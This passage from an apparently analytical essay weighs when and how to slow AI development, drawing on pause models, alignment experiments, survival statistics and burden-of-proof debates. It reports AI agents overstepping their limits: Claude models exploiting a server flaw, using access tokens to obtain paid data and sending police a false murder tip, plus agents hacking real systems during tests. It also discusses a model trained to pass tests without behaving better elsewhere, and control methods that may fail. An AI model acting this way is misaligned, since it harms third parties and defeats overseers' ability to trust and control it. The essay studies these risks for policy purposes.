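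If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, it would be enough for the company to learn for 7.5 months and then serve some customers. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 8 percent.

The size of the risk hardly affects these thresholds. When Gan reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent and tightens the ceiling in proportion, the minimum productivities are still 57 and 69 percent. But crediting research with half of the improvement, a modest change in how one reads the same example, gives a figure of 3.3 percent a month, at which no plan could keep both promises.

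A company could stay below the ceiling for 30 months and still accumulate a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan's cumulative risk is 8 percent because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### The same year spent in different ways

Gan compares several rules that each delay AI by at most a year. The table gives the chance of catastrophe, and its columns differ in how much of the later hazard a month of ordinary safety research removes. At full speed, the chance is 75 percent in every column.

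| How the company uses the year | 8.3% a month | 4.2% a month | 2.1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capability research throughout, with 25% of computing power for safety | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| A pause, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| A pause, with all computing power serving customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 68% | 81% | 87% |
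| Slowing down only when the hazard reaches a ceiling | 65% | 96% | over 99% |

Moving computing power to safety research before AI becomes very dangerous helps in every column, even when that research is a quarter as productive as assumed. The last two rules do much worse because most of their delay comes late in the period, when dangerous systems are already in use. They lower the monthly hazard, but it lasts much longer, so the total risk can be higher.

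That result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which would rather set a limit on risk than set fixed shares of computing power. But the result applies to a company that does nothing until it reaches the limit. A company could meet the same limit by investing in safety beforehand, and assessors who looked ahead could require it to do so.

### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project and Bostrom both expect time to be most valuable late in the process, when more capable AI is available for safety research.

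In Gan's model, the gain from a short pause, per month of waiting, is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is the cumulative risk still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the 18 months, the gain is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks as AI advances and turns negative shortly before month 16. By then the systems in use are very dangerous, and less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to prevent.

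Gan then lets safety research become three times as productive by the end of the period. The best time for a 12-month pause is still the very beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn at the start no longer protects the final system, the best time moves to month 2, but waiting until then barely reduces the risk. If both assumptions hold, the best time is month 9, and a pause then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the beginning.

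If the journey takes 36 months instead of 18, a late pause has a larger advantage. Under the same two assumptions, the best time to start pausing is month 26, and the pause lowers the risk by 50 percentage points instead of 44.

These results do not refute Bostrom, who makes much more favourable assumptions about late research. His typical schedule jumps from 5 to 70 percent a year once the system exists, which is more than a twentyfold rise in productivity in Gan's units. Bostrom also assumes that the finished system causes no harm until its makers deploy it. At the end of Gan's full-speed path, holding the system for one more month without further safety research would carry about a 45 percent risk. Much of the disagreement about timing therefore depends on whether developers can contain a very capable system while they study it.

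"Early" also has a narrow meaning here, since Gan counts time from when AI can fully automate software engineering. The model doesn't cover slowing down before then. Median forecasts from members of the AI Futures Project put that milestone between 2027 and 2030. The members agree that strong limits should apply once AI reaches it, but disagree about whether strong limits today would be clearly good or make little difference.

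A slowdown that starts before the milestone mostly lengthens the period before it, when AI may be less dangerous. But people who plan to wait for the milestone before slowing AI may miss their chance. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached this one.

### Will early lessons last?

The case for learning first depends on early discoveries remaining useful as AI becomes more capable. If they do, the case for Gan's learn-first plan holds even if safety research is 31 percent less productive than assumed. If half of the knowledge fades, the research must be about 7 percent more productive than assumed.

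A worse possibility is that protection fails suddenly. *Returning to ARC*, an online essay, considers monitoring, control and training methods meant to prevent an AI takeover. Even optimists typically expect these methods to break down eventually, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. The essay argues that nobody knows when this will happen. The methods may also share a weakness and all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

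In Gan's formula, knowledge reduces the hazard by the same proportion at every level of capability, unless that knowledge gradually fades. This rules out the case where methods that work on today's systems stop working near the end of the transition. In that case, a year of early research would protect the company during the safer part of the transition and do little in the last three months. That would strengthen the case for a late pause, or for a much longer one.

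### What happens to computing power during a pause

A pause can lower the risk of catastrophe because chips keep accumulating while a company waits. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The company resumes with four times as much computing power and passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly, so it is exposed to their state risk for less time. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because waiting then adds more risk than the faster passage later removes. The early pause could also raise the risk if rapid catch-up makes each step more dangerous.

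More computing power is a bigger problem when two countries pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower in the model takes 12 months to catch up, because it can copy less as the gap closes and must rely on its own slower research.

Now suppose both countries stop, and the follower later restarts in secret. The visible gap is unchanged, but the follower has more chips. If it restarts after one year of the pause, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the breach and respond, so inspections have to become more intensive and expensive.

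With Gan's example values for each country's gains and the cost of inspections, both governments would willingly keep the agreement for about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would last about 32 months. If they cost twice as much, neither country would gain enough from the pause to justify them, even at the start. Higher inspection costs therefore shorten the agreement in the model, but these figures cannot predict how long a real treaty would last, because Gan chose the values without evidence about what governments want.

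The model also estimates how much the time would help. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 80 percent, slightly higher than the chance for one country alone, because either country can cause it.

| Length of mutual pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

The second year is still very valuable in this scenario, but the example agreement would break down before that year ends. If both countries promised to do equally thorough safety research, the agreement would last about 25 months, because cooperation would be safer and therefore more attractive. Limiting the growth of computing power would also help, because that growth shortens the time to respond. If chips accumulated twice as fast, the agreement would last only about 11 months.

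A 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 29 percent risk, almost as low as a mutual pause of the same length, but it uses up the leader's entire lead. All these figures assume that the first country to finish makes the other country's AI harmless. If the follower instead completes its own system, with safety research that is half as productive, delay helps much less, and a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79 percent risk.

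### What recent alignment experiments can tell us

The closest available evidence on productivity comes from recent experiments that measure how well particular kinds of safety training work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They tested the models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one set of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time before the extra safety training.

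The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 percent.

Another method used examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. It achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth of the text. Although the advice looks quite unlike the tests, it also produced the best results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

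Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model directly on situations like those in the tests could improve its scores without improving its behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Other results differ on how long such improvements last. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the benefits survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents also shape what a model learns afterwards. Two models given the same later training could adopt different values because they had been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

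OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar method. The documents' effects tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

None of these experiments measures the hazard used in the timing models. If we treated the rate of misbehaviour in tests as the hazard, then at the research productivity Gan assumes, the fall from 22 to 15 percent would equal about four months of research, and the fall from 22 to 1 percent about three years. Yet both results come from the same model and the same tests, with different training examples. On the separate assessments that direct training failed to improve, the training would equal no research time.

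A test score also leaves out most of what determines the hazard. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of fictional dilemmas might be harmless in practice, or it might behave well until it has a real chance to seize power. The experiments used systems far weaker than those that pose most of the danger in Gan's scenario. They also measured training examples and test results, but not how many months of research an improvement took or how many the next one will take. The 8.3 percent a month in Gan's model is therefore still an assumption, like the 10 percent a year in Bostrom's examples.

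## How a time-of-perils model could be tested

Most figures in the timing models are judgements or assumptions, and nobody can rerun history to check them. But the time of perils hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence can count against each separately.

| Claim | What would count against it | When people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk was low before 1945 | Signs that natural events often brought humans close to extinction | Now |
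| Risk is high now | Few near misses, and few smaller disasters from the same causes | Partly now |
| Risk will fall and stay low | New dangers that keep arriving faster than protections | Over decades for a fall, never completely for lasting safety |
| Technology or wealth will lower it | Rich societies that spend no larger share on safety, or defences that never catch up | Over decades, starting now |
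| Superintelligence in particular will lower it | Advanced AI that adds more danger than it removes | Only after someone builds it |

The first claim has the best support, since *Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years, which makes a natural extinction rate above 0.007 percent a year very unlikely. Lasting safety is much harder to establish. People would need about 3 million years without a catastrophe to show from survival alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard is below one in a million a year. In practice, they would have to understand why the world had become safe.

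The claim about superintelligence is also hard to test because a bad result could be irreversible and a good one would prove little. Suppose people consider it equally likely that the risk from building it is 10 percent or 50 percent. If they build it and survive, the probability that the risk was 10 percent rises only from 50 to 64 percent. If existential risk then fell, they would still have to work out whether AI, greater wealth or better relations between countries had lowered it.

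Rising danger in the next few decades would not help much either in choosing between Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and Thorstad's pessimism, because both allow for it. They differ over what happens later and whether society responds to the danger in the meantime.

### What survival since 1945 shows

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without an existential catastrophe. If the hazard were a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−0.081), or about 0.92. At 1 percent a year, it would be e^(−0.81), or about 0.44. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2 in favor of the lower hazard, so someone who initially considered the two hazards equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about two thirds.

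That is a small change for two hazards that differ tenfold. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take 333 years of survival, until about 2278. Lower hazards are even harder to tell apart. Survival since 1945 favours 0.01 percent over 0.1 percent by only 1.08 to 1, and reaching a ratio of 20 would take more than 3,000 years.

The main estimates of background risk run from about 0.001 to 0.23 percent a year, and humanity's survival since 1945 is only 1.2 times as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest. Survival is strong evidence against very high risks, since at 3.7 percent a year humanity would have had only a 5 percent chance of lasting those 81 years. But it is almost no evidence about dangers that were absent for most of that time, such as advanced AI.

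### Only survivors can look back

Even a likelihood ratio of 2 is open to dispute, because nobody can observe their own extinction. If 1,000 worlds had a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and another 1,000 had a hazard of 1 percent, about 922 of the first group and 445 of the second would survive 81 years. People who reason as if they could be in any of the surviving worlds should put the chance that theirs has the lower hazard at 67 percent, which agrees with the ordinary calculation.

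Others object that there may be only one world, and that anyone in it who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whatever the hazard was. On this view, observers were certain to find this under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and people should keep their original odds.

A common reply uses the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, someone in 1945 could have written down the odds of surviving to 2026 under each hazard, and it seems odd to ignore the result just because nobody would have been left to record a failure.

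Treating one's own existence as evidence can lead to strange conclusions. Some versions of this reasoning favour any theory on which more people exist. A theory that implies a trillion times as many people as its rival would then start with an enormous advantage, before anyone had made any astronomical observations.

When comparing annual hazards of 0.1 and 1 percent, counting survival as evidence only changes the likelihood ratio from 1 to 2. It matters more for high hazards. The ordinary calculation, which counts survival, favours 0.1 percent over 5 percent a year by about 53 to 1. People who give survival no weight would need other evidence to reject the 5 percent figure.

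### Near misses

Near misses, crises that could have ended in catastrophe, are more common than catastrophes and so provide more evidence. If survivors observe *r* near misses a year, and each crisis has a chance *q* of ending in catastrophe, the yearly hazard is

*r* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

Dividing by 1 − *q* corrects for fatal crises, which survivors never see. The correction is small unless most crises are fatal. When *q* is 10 percent, survivors see 90 percent of all crises.

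Suppose historians count ten nuclear near misses since 1945. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in nuclear war, the hazard of such a war is about 0.01 percent a year. It is 0.12 percent if the chance was 1 in 100, and 1.4 percent if it was 1 in 10. The existential hazard is much lower. Even if every such war became a global catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply that only about 1 in 54 would end in extinction, so a 1.4 percent annual hazard of war would mean a 0.025 percent annual hazard of extinction.

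The count therefore matters less than *q*. Investigators can narrow down *q* by asking how many safeguards failed and why the last one held. A crisis that ends through luck suggests a higher *q* than one that a planned check stops early. Arkhipov, for example, was aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 only by chance.

If a time of perils is ending, near misses should become less frequent, and planned checks should stop a larger share of them. However, secrecy can make near misses appear to decline when they haven't, because governments often release military records decades late. A fair test would compare what historians knew in 1995 about the 1960s with what they know in 2026 about the 1990s.

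### Smaller disasters from the same causes

The causes of a possible extinction should usually produce smaller disasters first. Experts forecast a 0.3 percent annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or 1.5 percent with more capable AI. Twenty years without such an epidemic would favour the lower figure by only 1.3 to 1, whereas one epidemic in those years would favour the higher figure by about 4 to 1. But even after several epidemics, estimating the risk of extinction would require extrapolating far beyond 100,000 deaths.

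Cyberattacks are common enough to count every year, but their numbers are erratic. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled 429 incidents between August 2024 and September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *'A Call to Arms' as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). It classed nearly half as nationally significant, more than twice as many as the year before, and officials blamed ransomware and a growing dependence on digital systems. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the centre counted only 80 in the year to August 2026.

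The recorded number of serious incidents fell by about 60 percent in a year when AI was becoming much more capable. But the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, and criminal campaigns come in waves. When a count more than doubles one year and falls by more than half the next, detecting an effect of AI takes many years of data.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

The Kuznets curve in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model requires societies to give up a growing share of consumption for safety as they get richer, so growth in safety spending alone is not enough. If safety spending and the world economy both grow by 3 percent a year, safety spending doubles in less than 25 years, but its share of the economy stays the same.

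Researchers could test the model by comparing spending on nuclear risk reduction, pandemic defence and AI safety with world output in each decade since 1945. They would also have to estimate what people give up through bans and delays, because the model counts those losses as safety spending. The evidence so far is mixed. People sacrifice more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago, but funding for nuclear risk reduction and pandemic defence has been disappointing.

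Comparing rich countries with poor ones is easier but less relevant, because a country that makes its roads safer keeps most of the benefit, whereas preventing extinction is a global public good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their reasoning resembles Stokey's and Brock and Taylor's earlier models of environmental damage. But cleaner city air would be weak support for a similar curve in existential risk, because its benefits are also mostly local. Falling greenhouse gas emissions would be better support, because every country's emissions affect the others.

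In the model, safety spending rises as soon as people expect faster growth. Researchers could therefore run a faster test by checking whether safety budgets rose when economists raised their growth forecasts because of AI.

Supporters of the model should state in advance how large a rise they expect, and by when. Otherwise they could dismiss decades of flat spending as an early part of the curve, because the hazard in the published simulation peaks about 25 years from now. A rising share would show only that society responds to danger, and the response might still be too small or too late.

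### Do defences catch up?

If technology eventually makes the world safer, the harm from a new method of attack should rise as the method spreads and then fall as people adopt defences. Researchers could measure how long the fall takes for each new technology, and whether harm returns to its previous level. If the fall takes longer with each new technology, that would count against the hypothesis.

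AI in cybersecurity is an early example, with a forecast that can now be checked. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that in 2025 the NCSC predicted AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. The NCSC also expected most groups to use commercial or open models, and thought capable open models would make similar tools easier to build. Its November 2026 findings fit both predictions. This suggests that experts can foresee the general form of AI misuse a year or two ahead, although predicting more attacks was fairly safe.

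Defenders have not caught up yet. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are still immature. Yet the agency also found that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Much of the delay therefore comes from organisations failing to use existing defences, which faster invention alone would not fix.

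### Separating state risk from transition risk in AI

AI incidents could also help to show whether danger comes from having powerful systems or from building new ones. A simple model for the expected number of incidents in a month is

*N* = *aU* + *bG*,

where *U* is the amount of AI use that month and *G* is the gain in capability. State risk appears in *a*, the number of incidents per unit of use, and transition risk in *b*, the number per unit of new capability.

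Suppose a developer releases a more capable model in January and nothing else that year, while use stays constant. If there are ten incidents every month, before and after the release, the danger is state risk. If there are 40 in January, 20 in February and hardly any by June, it is transition risk. If the number instead jumps to 30 a month and stays there, the new model has raised the state risk. Anyone who looked only at January would mistake this for transition risk.

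A slowdown would have different effects under the three patterns. If incidents occur at a steady rate, a pause alone doesn't reduce them, but it gives people time to build defences. If incidents come in bursts, longer gaps between releases help only if developers use the extra time to make the next burst smaller. If each release permanently raises the rate, a pause delays the next rise, but harm continues at the present level.

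Capability and use usually grow together, which makes *a* and *b* hard to separate. Open models help because a downloaded copy doesn't change, so researchers can follow incidents involving the same model for years. Researchers also need to know how much people use each model, when each incident happened, how serious it was and how hard anyone looked for it.

Laboratory tests can show when AI capabilities improved without relying on incident reports. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The typical time for a successful attack fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours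 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cost fell from $429 to $168.

That is a sharp jump in capability followed by a large fall in cost. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the NCSC's Peter Haigh that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Researchers could now track whether similar attacks on real networks begin as such models become widely available, and whether those attacks later decline.

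Small incidents may also be a poor guide to the largest dangers. Petty misuse could accumulate steadily while the risk of an AI takeover is concentrated in a single step. The test is informative about catastrophe only if the same failures cause both small incidents and catastrophes.

### Attacks with cheap open models

The NCSC's November warning concerns programs that direct teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. Security testers first used these programs legitimately, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin reports that such attacks have risen markedly across several sectors since September. The leading program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

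The attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* also reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 machines. These figures roughly measure how far the tools have spread, but they don't measure attacks, and some of the users may be legitimate testers.

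The case seems to point to state risk, because the models are already in circulation, the methods are familiar, and attacks could keep increasing even if every leading company stopped work tomorrow. But part of the rise may be a burst that follows a new tool, since UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that it coincided with the appearance this year of free tools such as Artex and Cairn.

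Three months of reports without published totals are not enough to distinguish the two. If attacks per user stayed high through 2027 while models and tools stayed the same, that would be better evidence of state risk. A steady fall would suggest that defenders were catching up, and a jump with each better open model would suggest that capability was driving the rise. Even a clear result would concern thefts and disruption, which are far less severe than existential catastrophe.

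As with biological risk, pausing frontier development cannot withdraw models that are already available, but it could delay the next generation of open models, especially if their developers learn from leading companies.

### Anthropic's October report

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of these actions. Claude Mythos Preview, stuck on a calculation, found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens to get public data that normally costs money. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while performing example tasks on web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

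The timing of these cases does little to support transition risk. Companies run many of their tests while preparing new models, so the cases would cluster then even if the models were equally likely to misbehave at any other time. The cases also include a cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, which suggests that such behaviour is not limited to the most advanced systems. Greater skill can still make the consequences worse. Mythos Preview had to find and exploit a software flaw, while Haiku 4.5 only filled in a form.

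Another difficulty is that incidents can be discovered long after they happen. Anthropic started searching its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The company found the police tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore reflect when people searched for misbehavior as much as when it occurred.

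At least one similar incident does not have this problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, during a routine test on July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. This supports the view that the summer's cluster of incidents was partly real. But the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the incident may reflect the test conditions as much as new capability.

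The apparent rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers three earlier and more serious incidents, which Anthropic found among more than 141,000 test runs, or about 1 in 47,000. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, or about 1 in 120 million. All four came from one partner's tests. The tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude online. Neither rate measures the chance that a customer's AI agent will do something similar.

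Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. This fits a danger that grows with capability better than one that appears suddenly, but the company has not published a consistent series of measurements across models that would let outsiders track the growth.

Future counts will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal tests, which should reduce incidents even if the models themselves are no safer. It also built protections that blocked every reported case when it tried them, although they may miss new ones. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify the organisations affected. This may increase the number of incidents that become public, but it should eventually give researchers a better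 record.

### How far each observation should change minds

The ratings below are judgements about how much each observation should move someone between the four main positions. Rows that begin with "if" describe possible future findings.

| Observation | Position it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons | None of the four | Hardly at all |
| Luck has ended some nuclear near misses | Get through quickly, because waiting is more dangerous | Weakly |
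| If safety's share of spending rises for decades | Get through quickly | Moderately |
| If that share stays flat as societies get richer | No time of perils, or a slowdown until policy improves | Moderately |
| If defences repeatedly bring harm back down | Get through quickly | Moderately, after several technologies |
| If AI incidents per unit of use stay constant between releases | Against a long slowdown that leaves existing systems unprotected | Moderately for misuse, weakly for AI takeover |
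| If AI incidents follow new capabilities and fade as developers fix problems | A short delay or a longer slowdown | Moderately for misuse, weakly for AI takeover |
| Attacks using cheap open models rose in autumn 2026 | Against relying only on a frontier pause | Weakly |
| Claude took unintended actions on real websites | A short delay or a longer slowdown, to allow more testing | Weakly |
| If near misses and smaller disasters almost stop for a century after superintelligence arrives | Against the view that there is no time of perils | Strongly, but too late to guide the decision to build it |

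## Who should have to prove what?

The best test of whether superintelligence would end the time of perils can come only after someone has built it. Governments and companies therefore have to choose a pace for AI development on weak evidence, and supporters and opponents of slowing down often argue that the other side has the burden of proof.

### What the burden of proof includes

The burden of proof is the duty to supply enough evidence or lose the decision. The phrase covers who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if nobody can produce enough. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution must show guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and if it fails, the defendant goes free.

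A rule can require one side to produce the evidence and still favour that side if doubt remains. For example, a drug regulator could make manufacturers run the trials but let them start selling automatically if officials raised no objection within 90 days.

The burden of proof is especially important for AI because the tests are imperfect. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches 60 percent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes still has about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. If auditors have to find evidence of danger to block a release, the company can release the model. If the company has to show that the risk is below 1 percent, it can't release the model unless it passes a test that catches about 96 percent of dangerous models.

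### The case for putting the burden on developers

In *Shifting the burden of proof*, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil argues that developers should have to supply evidence of safety for a government body to review. Wasil objects to assuming that a model is safe unless testers find something wrong with it. One reason is that extinction would be far worse than getting safe AI a few years or decades late. Another is that tests may miss dangers, especially if a model has incentives to hide them. Developers also have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside auditors. If auditors had to find the danger, a company might benefit from telling them as little as possible.

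Wasil cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires drug companies to run trials in several phases and wait for approval. *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes the same point about other high-risk industries with mature risk management, where manufacturers must show that their activities are acceptably safe.

There is also an argument from fairness. Developers choose to create the risk, and they profit if things go well, while everyone else is exposed to it without having agreed. Carlsmith thinks that if a company's mistake could kill everyone, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use) should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The law should forbid the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026)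 traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk from AI need exceptionally good evidence, since wrongly dismissing an existential risk could be worse than either of those mistakes.

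Price illustrates the danger of ignoring experts with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned of a disaster. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

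The Challenger case supports outside review, because the people under pressure to launch also judged the risk. But it is no guide to how long to delay AI. Waiting for a warmer day would have made the shuttle safer with little downside, whereas nobody knows how quickly waiting makes superintelligence safer.

### The precautionary principle

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often appeal to the precautionary principle. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains that many trace the principle to the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which said that governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage for lack of full scientific certainty. The principle has no single accepted definition. Its most controversial versions reverse the burden of proof, so that a company that wants to build a factory near a fragile habitat must show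 that the factory is safe, where before regulators had to show that it was dangerous.

The Rio wording is weaker than this. It only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, so someone who accepts it still has to ask what a slowdown would achieve and what would be lost.

The stronger versions of the precautionary principle allow people to take a course only after showing that it carries no serious risk of irreversible harm. Building superintelligence might cause extinction, but waiting leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so these versions would forbid both. Advocates of precaution could reply that the risk from AI is larger, but then they are comparing risks, and the principle no longer settles the matter by itself.

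Applying the principle also requires cooperation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AI. But companies and countries compete. One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof*, another version of Wasil's essay, worried that overly strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one develop advanced AI first.

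### The case for putting the burden on those who want a slowdown

In an online debate about pausing AI, one sceptic argued that societies have rarely made inventors prove safety in advance. Governments usually let people develop a technology freely and restricted it later if it did harm, as they did with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even the FDA did not require proof of safety until 1938. The sceptic accepted that AI would probably need heavy regulation eventually, but thought that most arguments that AI is dangerous were still too abstract to justify it.

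Others replied that governments now require safety checks for buildings, bridges, electronics and toys, and that engineers are expected to look for hazards before anything goes wrong. The sceptic answered that these rules rest on decades of experience with the products. Another participant said that treating AI as just another technology was like moving dragons under the rules for livestock.

The historical pattern is a weak guide to extinction risk from the AI transition, which might give no survivable warning. Asbestos and leaded petrol harmed many people before governments acted, and governments could learn from the harm only because societies survived it. The pattern is more relevant to dangers that cause smaller disasters first, such as cyberattacks, since regulators can respond to early incidents.

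A better argument is that a strict burden of proof could amount to a ban. A commenter on Wasil's essay pointed out that nobody knows what proof that an AI model is safe would look like, so literally requiring it would stop all development. If officials accepted something less, they might demand thousands of pages that only large companies could afford to write, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

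Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a related argument in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 debate. Ball said that aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as whether turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than asking manufacturers to prove that the plane will never crash. It is much harder to decide which claims would show that a general AI system is safe, because people can use it for almost anything. Ball also feared that industries threatened by AI would use an approval process to block useful changes, for instance by demanding that a model cause no job losses.

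Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered that regulators need only specify which harms are unacceptable and let companies work out how to avoid them. For example, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 years. This addresses the complaint about proving a negative, since a limit on risk does not require certainty. But reactor engineers can estimate this risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while AI developers have no comparable data on how often a superintelligent system would try to take control.

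Ball preferred to rely mostly on liability, under which companies pay for harm caused by recklessness. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball agreed that liability fails in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for other kinds of public policy. But he found the evidence for a risk of extinction unpersuasive.

Not all supporters of a slowdown want literal proof of safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that standard because such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. Any mathematical proof about an AI's behaviour relies on assumptions about the real world that could be wrong. One of Wasil's commenters suggested the term "burden of evidence" instead of "burden of proof".

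Even that standard may be hard to meet. The forum post *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that developers are unlikely to produce the kind of safety case that would justify great confidence. If the post is right, companies will often fail to meet the standard, so what happens when they fail matters more than who has the burden of proof.

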